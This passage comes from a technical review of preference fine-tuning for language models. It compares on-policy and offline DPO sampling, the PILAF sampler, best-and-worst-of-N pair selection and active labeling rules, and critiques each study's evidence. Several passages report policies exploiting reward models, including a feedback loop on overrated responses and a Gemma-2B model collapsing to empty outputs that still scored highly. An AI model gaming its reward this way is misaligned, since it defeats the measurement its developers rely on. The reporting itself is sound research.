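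Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when the choice matters, in experiments ranging from simple problems with a small set of options to language models trained on the AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback data. Sampling from the current policy helped most when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy. Training on fixed data could work well when the reference policy already gave good responses often. In the programming example, fresh samples should therefore help if people want type C answers and matter much less if they want type A.

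They found a separate benefit from losses that, like DPO's, push down the probability of bad responses. The two benefits added to each other.

In both studies, a model trained on old labels labeled the new responses, so fresh samples helped even though people had provided no new labels. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the oracle judges each new response directly, so sampling from the current policy also adds new information about the reward. This setup is closer to a project that pays people to label responses every round.

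More recent tests show that the current policy is not always the best source of responses. *InCo-DPO* (2025) compared a model's own responses with those of the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For Mistral-Base, which had received little training after its initial stage, the stronger model's responses led to a significantly higher score on AlpacaEval 2. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the model's own responses worked better. *InCo-DPO* attributes this to a trade-off between the quality of the responses and how close they are to what the model would write. That explanation is plausible, but two base-versus-instruct comparisons across different model families can't establish it. Every pair also consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a batch, so the experiment didn't test vanilla pairs.

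*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) similarly reports that the data a model needs changes as alignment proceeds. Some researchers train on the model's own responses from the start, while others train first on outside data.

The task may matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) kept the algorithm fixed and varied only where the pairs came from. It reports evidence that a model's own responses help mostly on tasks with a right answer, such as math, and make little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. This would fit the small gap that Tang and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena data.

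Differences in labeling budget may also explain mixed results. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO for predicting the structure of a protein, with five seeds and the same number of oracle queries for each method. The two methods performed almost equally at 100 queries. At 1,000, online DPO reached a TM-score (structural similarity, with a maximum of 1) of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Offline DPO had no way to use extra queries to improve its samples. The experiment used a single protein, and it is hard to say how far the results apply to language.

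*CroCo* (2026), which tunes language models on their own generations across languages, found the opposite. Its online version generated 16 responses and scored them with a Skywork reward model, from the same family used in PILAF's experiments. Offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied much more. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop, in which the policy keeps generating responses that the reward model overrates and is then trained on them. The comparison doesn't prove that this was the cause, but such a loop is a risk whenever the labeler is a fixed model.

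Sampling from the current policy is also a matter of degree. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a "semi-online" version of DPO that updates the generating model every $s$ training steps. With $s = 1$ this is online DPO, and with a large $s$ it resembles iterative DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a compromise that takes less compute, which is to generate one batch from the model before training and mix it with existing data. Researchers could call the pairs "on-policy" in all of these cases, although the model may have changed a great deal since generating them.

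### PILAF's experiments

PILAF starts from the current policy and changes the distribution that responses are sampled from, so comparing it with vanilla sampling is a more direct test of whether that change helps. Feng and colleagues trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 161,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and tested it on 8,550 more. A Skywork reward model served as the oracle, both labeling the pairs and scoring the trained policies.

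They compared four samplers: vanilla sampling, PILAF, a "hybrid" that draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference, and best-and-worst-of-8 chosen by DPO's implicit reward. The objective $J$ in the table is the average reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence, so higher is better:

| Setting | Sampler | Reward | KL | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Vanilla | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
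| | Best-and-worst-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| | Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |
| Online DPO | Vanilla | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| | Best-and-worst-of-8 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| | Hybrid | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |
| Online DPO, overfitted start | Vanilla | −3.95 | 39.85 | −7.93 |
| | Best-and-worst-of-8 | −4.49 | 27.90 | −7.28 |
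| | Hybrid | −6.00 | 18.20 | −7.82 |
| | PILAF | −3.54 | 26.45 | −6.19 |

PILAF has the best objective in all three settings, mostly because its policies stay closer to the reference. In iterative DPO it beats vanilla sampling by 1.38, with 0.36 from higher reward and 1.02 from a smaller KL penalty. In online DPO the two methods earn nearly equal rewards, and almost 90% of PILAF's advantage comes from the smaller penalty.

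Stopping vanilla training earlier would also reduce its KL divergence, but probably not enough to match PILAF's trade-off between reward and KL. Feng and colleagues measured both every 50 steps and report that PILAF had the better trade-off throughout training. Best-and-worst-of-8 came closer to PILAF. In online DPO, it followed a similar reward-KL curve but hadn't gone as far along it by the end, so a longer run might have closed the gap.

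The size of PILAF's effect is a little surprising, since half of its pairs are vanilla and the tilt on the others is small. Repeated runs would help show whether the effect is reliable, but Feng and colleagues report no repeats, seeds or error bars. In Shi and colleagues' Iterative-Prompt experiment, the average test reward had a spread of about 0.3 across seeds for two of the samplers. That experiment used a different reward model, so the scales don't match and the comparison is rough, but the spread is still a reason to be cautious about reward differences like PILAF's 0.36 and 0.08.

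The hybrid results are hard to interpret. For online DPO, a reward of −6.42 and a KL of 16.46 should give an objective of −8.07, not −8.96, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The numbers in all the other rows are consistent. The hybrid would still come last if the objective were −8.07. The hybrid also used XPO's modified loss with its exploration bonus, so its results don't isolate the effect of changing the sampler.

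In the third setting, Feng and colleagues started from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset. PILAF's advantage over vanilla sampling grew from 0.69 to 1.74. They suggest that PILAF explores more widely and so can escape a bad region where vanilla sampling gets stuck. But every sampler reached a higher reward from this start than from the normal one, and PILAF also reached a higher objective. These runs may have been longer, or the overfitting may have done less harm than expected, so it is hard to treat this as a clean test of recovery from a poor policy.

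Feng and colleagues also claim that PILAF cuts annotation and computing costs by over 40% in iterative DPO, because it reached the other samplers' final rewards around halfway through training. However, iterative DPO collects all the labels for a round before training on them, so reaching those rewards early doesn't reduce the number of labels. To save on annotation, a developer would have to label fewer prompts, and Feng and colleagues don't report trying this.

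Whether DPO is online or iterative seems to matter more than the choice of sampler. Vanilla sampling scored −7.11 in online DPO and −13.68 in iterative DPO, a difference almost five times as large as PILAF's advantage in the iterative setting. The comparison is not controlled, because the sampling temperature was 1.0 in the online runs and 0.7 in the iterative ones, and the amount of training may also have differed. But it agrees with Shi and colleagues' results, in which using an up-to-date model improved results more than tilting its distribution did.

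None of the four samplers had much chance of finding very rare responses, because all the runs sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability at each step. The experiments therefore test how well PILAF learns from responses the policy already gives fairly often, and they provide little evidence about how well it explores rare ones.

PILAF is closely related to Shi and colleagues' sampler, but neither paper compares the two. Feng and colleagues left Shi and colleagues' sampler out of their experiments because it has more settings to tune. They also left out a method that trains 20 reward models to guide exploration, which they estimate would need at least six times as much compute.

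### Generating many responses and keeping two

Instead of tilting the probabilities during generation, a researcher can generate ordinary responses and throw most of them away. Rejection sampling does this in a way that has an exact target. Draw $y$ from the reference policy and keep it with probability

$$e^{\,(r(x, y) - r_{\max})/\beta}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The responses that survive have the same distribution as the optimal policy's, because both multiply the reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. As Shi and colleagues describe it, Liu and colleagues (2023) used rejection sampling to bring the data closer to the optimal policy before DPO training began.

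In the programming example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and $\beta = 1$, this keeps 5% of type A answers, 14% of type B and all of type C. About one draw in eight is kept, so a pair takes around 17 draws. Type C makes up 42% of the kept answers, compared with 5% of all draws. With $\beta = 0.1$, nearly every kept answer is type C, so the labeler would mostly compare type C answers with each other. In practice nobody knows $r$, so a reward model's scores must be used instead.

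Best-and-worst-of-N is simpler and seems to be more common. Dong and colleagues (2024) used it with eight responses per prompt and a reward model as the scorer. *BEACON* (2025) uses 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and drops prompts whose responses all get the same score. It also tests an adaptive version that starts with three responses and may generate more. In these methods the scores determine both the pair and the winner, so there is no separate labeling step. Feng and colleagues tested only the implicit-reward version, so their results don't show how well the usual version works.

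The most systematic study of which two responses to keep is by Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They first tried the usual recipe with 5 to 200 responses per prompt. Performance on AlpacaEval 2 mostly fluctuated or fell as the number of responses grew, even though the best of 200 should be better than the best of 5.

To find out why, they generated 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM. The scores for a prompt roughly followed a normal distribution with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (here not the sigmoid). They picked out seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs. They trained a separate model on each kind of pair, starting from four different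 models, for a total of 84. When the winner was always the highest-scoring response, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (which adjust for the judge's preference for long answers) were:

| Losing response | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruct | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
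| $\mu - \sigma$ | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| $\mu$ | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

All four models did best when the losing response scored about two standard deviations below the mean. For three of them, using the lowest-scoring response as the loser worked worse than using an average one. The models trained on the most extreme pairs had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Training on pairs whose two responses had similar scores also worked badly, and the loss hardly fell.

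Their claim that the position $\mu - 2\sigma$ is crucial seems too strong. For the instruct version of Llama, any loser between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and $\mu$ gave nearly the same result. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a win rate near 48% has a standard error of almost 2 points, and they trained only one model for each kind of pair. A safer reading is that the loser should be clearly worse than the winner but not the worst response available.

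Their practical recipe fits this reading. It pairs the best of $n$ responses with the worst of five, which they describe as a good proxy for $\mu - 2\sigma$. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but the recipe still works. Performance generally rose as $n$ went from 5 to 200, and they saw similar gains with a Skywork reward model in place of ArmoRM.

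The gains require a lot of sampling, however. With 400 responses per prompt, the instruct version of Llama reached 49.1% with the new recipe, compared with 42.0% when the best and worst of the same 400 were paired. But an earlier paper had reported 48.2% for the ordinary recipe with five responses. Most of the new recipe's gain at 400 comes from avoiding a problem that a small batch doesn't have.

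Xiao and colleagues did not test vanilla pairs, but their results suggest roughly how such pairs would perform. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two random responses averages about $0.6\sigma$ above the mean and the worse one about $0.6\sigma$ below. On the instruct version of Llama, the tested pairs closest to those positions scored between 31% and 44%, compared with 48% for the best pairs. A vanilla dataset mixes narrow and wide gaps, so its result need not be the average of these scores. Still, this is probably the best evidence here that selecting from a larger batch can beat two plain draws by a wide margin, at least when a good reward model does the selecting.

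If a developer already has a reward model good enough to rank 200 responses, there may be little left for human labelers to do. The studies of best-and-worst-of-N show how to get the most out of an existing reward model, but not which two responses a person should compare when no such model exists.

### What an oracle reward model cannot show

Feng and colleagues and Shi and colleagues each used a single reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. A policy that learns to exploit that model's mistakes gets a higher score, so a sampler could look better because it finds those mistakes faster. The feedback loop that *CroCo* describes would not show up in either experiment. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that reward model scores are not enough, and say they lacked the resources for public benchmarks. Feng and colleagues leave human labeling to future work.

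Using a different judge helps. Xiao and colleagues tested on AlpacaEval 2. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) also used it to compare online vanilla DPO with XPO and several other variants. But its best result came from combining three changes to the loss, so it provides little evidence about sampling. AlpacaEval 2 is also an automatic judge and may share some of a reward model's biases.

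Simulated labels are also much cleaner than human ones. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the loss for each pair uses the exact probability that each response wins, as if an unlimited number of people had been asked. Feng and colleagues' oracle gives a single preference, but probably a very consistent one. Xiao and colleagues plotted Skywork scores for 400 responses to each of two prompts, and the standard deviations were 3.7 and 5.4. If scores like these go into the Bradley-Terry formula without rescaling, two simulated labelers would agree on 86% to 90% of random pairs, compared with about 65% for OpenAI's researchers judging two summaries from the same policy.

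This could make vanilla sampling look better than it would with people, who make more errors when the two responses are similar. A method that keeps clearly different responses would lead to fewer of those errors. But a reward model can also make the alternatives look better, since a sampler designed to produce unusual responses may generate text that gets a high score but that a person would immediately reject.

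Finally, an oracle has only one set of preferences, so an experiment with a single reward model as the oracle can't show how the sampler affects the outcome when labelers disagree, however many seeds it uses.

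## Experiments that choose which pairs to label

A researcher can generate more pairs than the labeling budget covers and use active selection to choose which to label. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this beats choosing pairs at random, which amounts to vanilla sampling if all the candidates come from one policy.

### An early gain with small models

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) reported an early positive result in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. In each round, they drew a few thousand prompts, generated two responses to each from the current policy, and had GPT-4 label 128 of the pairs. They then retrained the starting model with DPO on all the labels collected so far. Their preferred rule picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, where the policy predicts a winner most confidently.

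The argument for labeling a pair whose label the model can already predict depends on the weight that DPO gives each pair. With an implicit gap of 2, the weight is 0.88 if the prediction is wrong and 0.12 if it is right. Pairs that the model gets confidently wrong therefore cause the largest updates, and Muldrew and colleagues expected to find many of them early in training. When they examined the labeled pairs afterwards, they found that the rule had picked many.

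They tested the rule on two tasks: continuing movie reviews in a positive tone with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and summarizing Reddit posts with an 805-million-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4 also judged the results, comparing the reviews with the starting model's and the summaries with human-written ones. The win rates, averaged over nine seeds, were:

| Labels | Reviews, random | Reviews, selected | Summaries, random | Summaries, selected |
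|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67% | 68% | 51% | 52% |
| 256 | 76% | 82% | 55% | 56% |
| 384 | | | 55% | 58% |
| 512 | 84% | 87% | 56% | 60% |
| 768 | 88% | 90% | | |

Selection made no clear difference in the first round, when every implicit reward was still zero and the rule had no basis for choosing between pairs. In every later round, it beat random sampling on reviews by more than three standard errors. The evidence for summaries is weaker, but training on 384 selected labels did at least as well as training on 512 random ones.

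Muldrew and colleagues also tried picking prompts by entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many different responses. This did little by itself, and adding it to the main rule helped only on reviews. (They add up log-probabilities over all the tokens, so the measure probably also favors prompts that get long responses.)

The main rule also chooses prompts, since each prompt supplies one pair and only the top 128 pairs get labels. Some of its gain may come from better prompts. It also requires a lot of generation, with 16 pairs generated for each labeled pair on summaries and 31 on reviews.

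### A similar rule with newer models

Oh and colleagues tested a combined version of these rules in online DPO. The combined rule first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap. They used four newer models with up to 7 billion parameters, and prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. One of three reward models or a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family labeled the pairs and also scored the trained policy against the SFT model. They ran each setup with three seeds, and the training settings imply about 10,000 labels per run.

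They conclude that selection gave no consistent gain in win rate, but their full results look worse for selection. Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model they report. In six of the ten combinations where selection led, the random baseline's general ability had collapsed. In the other four, selection led by 2 points or less. With GPT-5 judges, random pairs won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. On general instructions with the full GPT-5 as judge, the policy trained on random pairs beat the SFT model 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the policy trained on selected pairs.

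Oh and colleagues tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to detect collapses. A policy can collapse while its win rate rises, because a reward model may give high scores to useless text. In one example with Gemma-2B, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero, yet the reward model scored the empty responses above the SFT model's more than 70% of the time.

Selection appeared to prevent some of these collapses. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with one reward model and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, accuracy changed by less than half a point with either reward model. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may make fragile training runs more stable.

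However, the evidence for this is thin. On general instructions with a third reward model, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with either method. With the same instructions and reward model, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with selected pairs in one setup where random pairs gained 1.1. In total, average losses of more than 9 points occurred in six combinations with random pairs and three with selected pairs. The very large spread across seeds suggests that many of these averages reflect a single collapsed run out of three, so the six-to-three split could easily be due to chance.

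Similar rules helped in 2024 and failed in 2026, and there are two possible explanations. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models have already learned most of what they need, so nearly any pair of their responses gives a good enough signal. The other explanation comes from the DPO weight. If a pair has an implicit gap of 2 and the policy's prediction is wrong a quarter of the time, the pair's average weight is 0.31, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no gap. The average rises above 0.5 only if the prediction is wrong more often than right. A rule that favors confident predictions may therefore pick pairs that hardly change a policy whose predictions are mostly correct. This would explain why selected pairs often led to lower win rates and smaller losses of ability, but neither explanation has been tested directly.

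Selection also made each cycle of labeling and training take 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9. The delay would matter much less with human labelers, because if each cycle covers 64 pairs, the extra computing adds under three seconds per label.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and they note that methods based on diversity might behave differently. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes such a method for reward models. It selects pairs the reward model is uncertain about, and also favors prompts unlike those already chosen. This should keep a batch from filling with versions of the same question.

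### Choosing among thirty models' responses

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules for picking two responses from their pool of 30 models. They applied each rule to the same set of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, picking one pair per prompt, so differences between the rules' results cannot come from better prompts. A large Qwen model scored responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average was labeled as preferred.

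Five of the rules need predicted rewards and a measure of uncertainty. To get these, the researchers trained 20 small networks on the internal representations of an existing reward model. The average of the 20 predictions is the predicted reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. The networks trained on the new labels after every 64 prompts. The five rules work as follows:

- InfoMax picks the pair whose win probability is most uncertain, regardless of quality.
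- Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) draws a plausible reward for each response from within its range of uncertainty and picks the highest. It then draws again to pick the second response.
- MaxMinLCB looks for the response with the best worst-case chance of winning against any rival, then pairs it with its toughest rival.
- Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) picks the highest response in one random draw and the lowest in another.
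- DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response would have the greatest chance of beating the other if its reward were at the top of its range and the other's were at the bottom.

InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, problems in which a learner finds the best options by comparing two at a time. Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to find pairs whose responses differ greatly in quality instead.

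They took this idea from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that a model can learn from a pair even if the winning response is weak, as long as it is better than the losing one. For example, a labeler who prefers a clumsy explanation of a bug to no explanation still shows that explanations are good. The paper cites earlier work in which models improved by training on pairs of wrong answers, with the less wrong one as the winner. DeltaQwen in the comparison is the delta learning method described earlier, which uses two Qwen 3 models.

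The remaining baselines were random pairs, UltraFeedback's rule, and MaxMin, which uses the judge to find the best and worst of all 30 responses. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of pairs and measured its average gain on four benchmarks covering math, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. They also trained a reward model on each set and tested it on RewardBench 2.

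| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Winner's score | Loser's score | DPO gain | RewardBench 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
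| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The DPO results fit the delta learning hypothesis well. DTS found better winners than DRTS but paired them with losers that were almost as good, and its gain was less than a fifth of DRTS's. DeltaQwen's winners were about as good as those in the random pairs, but its losers were worse, and its gain was three times as large as that from random pairs. A gap of about 1.6 points between winner and loser seems to have been enough, since the rules with larger gaps did no better than DeltaQwen.

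A large part of the gain comes from the chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. DRTS still has a clear advantage on the other three benchmarks, with an average gain of 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random pairs.

The reward-model results are less convincing. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five seeds, the average RewardBench 2 gains were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as for random pairs. The average DPO gains also fell, to 0.114 and 0.101, but stayed well above the random baseline. The drop may be partly because the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and kept those that did best on these benchmarks. Random selection has no such settings, so the comparison in the table favors the active rules.

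### Choosing uncertain pairs for a reward model

While DRTS looks for large gaps, Zhao and Jun look for pairs whose winner is still in doubt. Their practical rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{width of the confidence interval} - |\text{estimated reward gap}|$$

where the width is measured from the center of the interval to either end. A negative value means that the order of the pair is already settled.

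In their example, nine of ten unrelated pairs have a reward gap of 1 and the tenth has a gap of 0.1. The number of labels needed to settle a pair is roughly proportional to one over the squared gap, so the hard pair needs about 100 times as many as an easy one. A rule designed to keep all the confidence intervals equally narrow continues labeling all ten pairs until the hard one is settled, which takes about 1,000 units of labeling. The new rule drops the easy pairs early and takes about 109.

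Zhao and Jun tested the rule on pairs from HH-RLHF, collecting labels in batches of 50 and averaging over 50 runs. The reward model was a linear function of embeddings from a small Gemma 2 model, whose own parameters stayed fixed. They compared five other ways of choosing pairs:

- random selection;
- uncertainty sampling, which picks the smallest estimated gap;
- selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first whose winner is in doubt;
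- the method of Das and colleagues, which picks the widest confidence interval;
- D-optimal design.

The new rule predicted held-out preferences most accurately. D-optimal design did well at first but stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. This makes sense because the new rule combines the two. The widths differ most early on, and the estimated gaps become reliable enough to be useful later.

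They also used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses from a Qwen model to each of 1,000 new prompts, and had two larger reward models score the picks. The new rule did better than all five alternatives according to both, though some of the confidence intervals included no difference. Zhao and Jun did not fine-tune a language model on the results, and they leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the final policy.

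### Why the results differ

The four studies differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare directly:

| Study | Candidates | Pairs the rule favors | Labels | What they trained | Result against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Two per prompt from the current policy | Large implicit gap | Up to 768 | Policy, with DPO | Up to 6 points better |
| Oh and colleagues | Several per prompt from the current policy | High entropy, large implicit gap | About 10,000 | Policy, with online DPO | Usually worse |
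| Melikidze and colleagues | One from each of 30 models | Large predicted gap (DRTS, DeltaUCB) | About 60,000 | Policy and reward model | Much better for DPO, about equal for reward models |
| Zhao and Jun | Existing HH-RLHF pairs | Winner in doubt | Batches of 50 | Linear reward model | More accurate |

The selection rule is the best-tested explanation for why results differ between experiments. Melikidze and colleagues varied only the rule, and with DPO some rules did far better than random selection while others did worse. So it makes little sense to ask whether active selection works in general. But the rule cannot explain why Muldrew's and Oh's experiments had opposite results, since their rules were so similar. Those experiments differed in the models, the number of labels, and whether training restarted after each round, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

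The source of the predicted gap may also matter. DRTS uses a separate model built on an existing reward model, whereas Oh and colleagues use the policy's implicit reward. Both rules select pairs with large predicted gaps, but a judge might not see a large difference between two responses just because their implicit rewards are far apart. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of estimate on the same candidates.

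Selection probably helps more when the candidates come from many models. Two responses from one policy are often about equally good, while a pool of models ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters produces both very good and very bad ones. Melikidze and colleagues tested part of this by running DRTS on smaller pools. Using only the 15 largest models made the results much worse, but the five largest and five smallest together did nearly as well as all 30. They did not test a single-model pool. Xiao and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, suggest that one model can produce pairs with a useful gap in quality if a good reward model picks them from a large enough batch.

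How well a selection rule performs also depends on whether the pairs are used for DPO or to train a reward model. InfoMax was among the worst rules for DPO, yet its reward model scored slightly above the one trained on random pairs. DeltaQwen had the best DPO result but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, because DeltaQwen's responses always come from the same two models.

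Even among methods that train a policy directly, the advantage of selection varies. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token, the gain was 0.166 for random pairs, 0.181 for DRTS and 0.175 for DeltaUCB. Changing the seed alone can shift a SimPO result by about 0.015. With IPO, the gain was 0.123 for random pairs, 0.158 for DRTS and 0.126 for DeltaUCB. Random pairs with SimPO had a higher average gain than any selection rule with DPO, although this was mostly due to AlpacaEval 2. A researcher who uses random pairs might gain as much by changing the loss as by selecting pairs.

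The effect of the label budget is less clear. As labels accumulated in Muldrew and colleagues' experiments, selection's lead on reviews shrank from 6 points to 2, which fits the expectation that selection helps most when labels are scarce, but its lead on summaries grew from 1 point to 4. Melikidze and colleagues found that with DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat 60,000 random pairs. With IPO and SimPO, random pairs did well only when there were many of them, which suggests that selection could still reduce the number of labels needed with those methods, even if the final results are similar.

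### Close pairs or large gaps

With DPO, the rules that selected for large reward gaps did well, and those that chose the closest pairs did badly. According to the statistical theory, however, a reward model learns more from a label that is hard to predict, which seems to favor pairs with similar rewards. Part of this conflict comes from oversimplifying the theory, because the most informative gap can be moderate rather than zero.

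Zhao and Jun provide evidence against labeling only near-ties. In a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, all the hard pairs depended on the same feature. Uncertainty sampling chose mostly hard pairs, so its labels gave little information about the other features, and it did much worse than every other method, including random selection.

DTS and MaxMinLCB also do not test the theory, because both are designed to find the best responses. The two responses in their pairs are close in quality because both are excellent, and these methods might choose such a pair even if labeling it would do little to improve the reward model. InfoMax selects for uncertainty directly, which is closer to what the theory recommends, and it did reasonably well at training a reward model, the task the theory addresses.

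Close pairs also matter less for training a policy, because giving the slightly worse of two excellent answers does little harm. A policy that still makes obvious mistakes may benefit more from pairs with large quality gaps, which clearly show what to avoid.

Errors in the labels probably make close pairs less useful for DPO. If two responses are almost equally good, the winner may depend on the judge's quirks, but the DPO loss does not depend on how large the win was. The judge that Melikidze and colleagues used agreed with people on only 63% of AlpacaEval comparisons. They plausibly suggest that pairs with large gaps give a less noisy signal, but they did not test this by adding or removing label errors. In the theory, a wrong label on a close pair does less damage, because the estimate combines it with many other labels that involve the same features.

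Selecting pairs by reward gap alone does not distinguish close pairs whose answers are good in different ways from those whose answers are nearly identical. According to the theory, the first kind is the most valuable to label, while the second can cause likelihood displacement in DPO.
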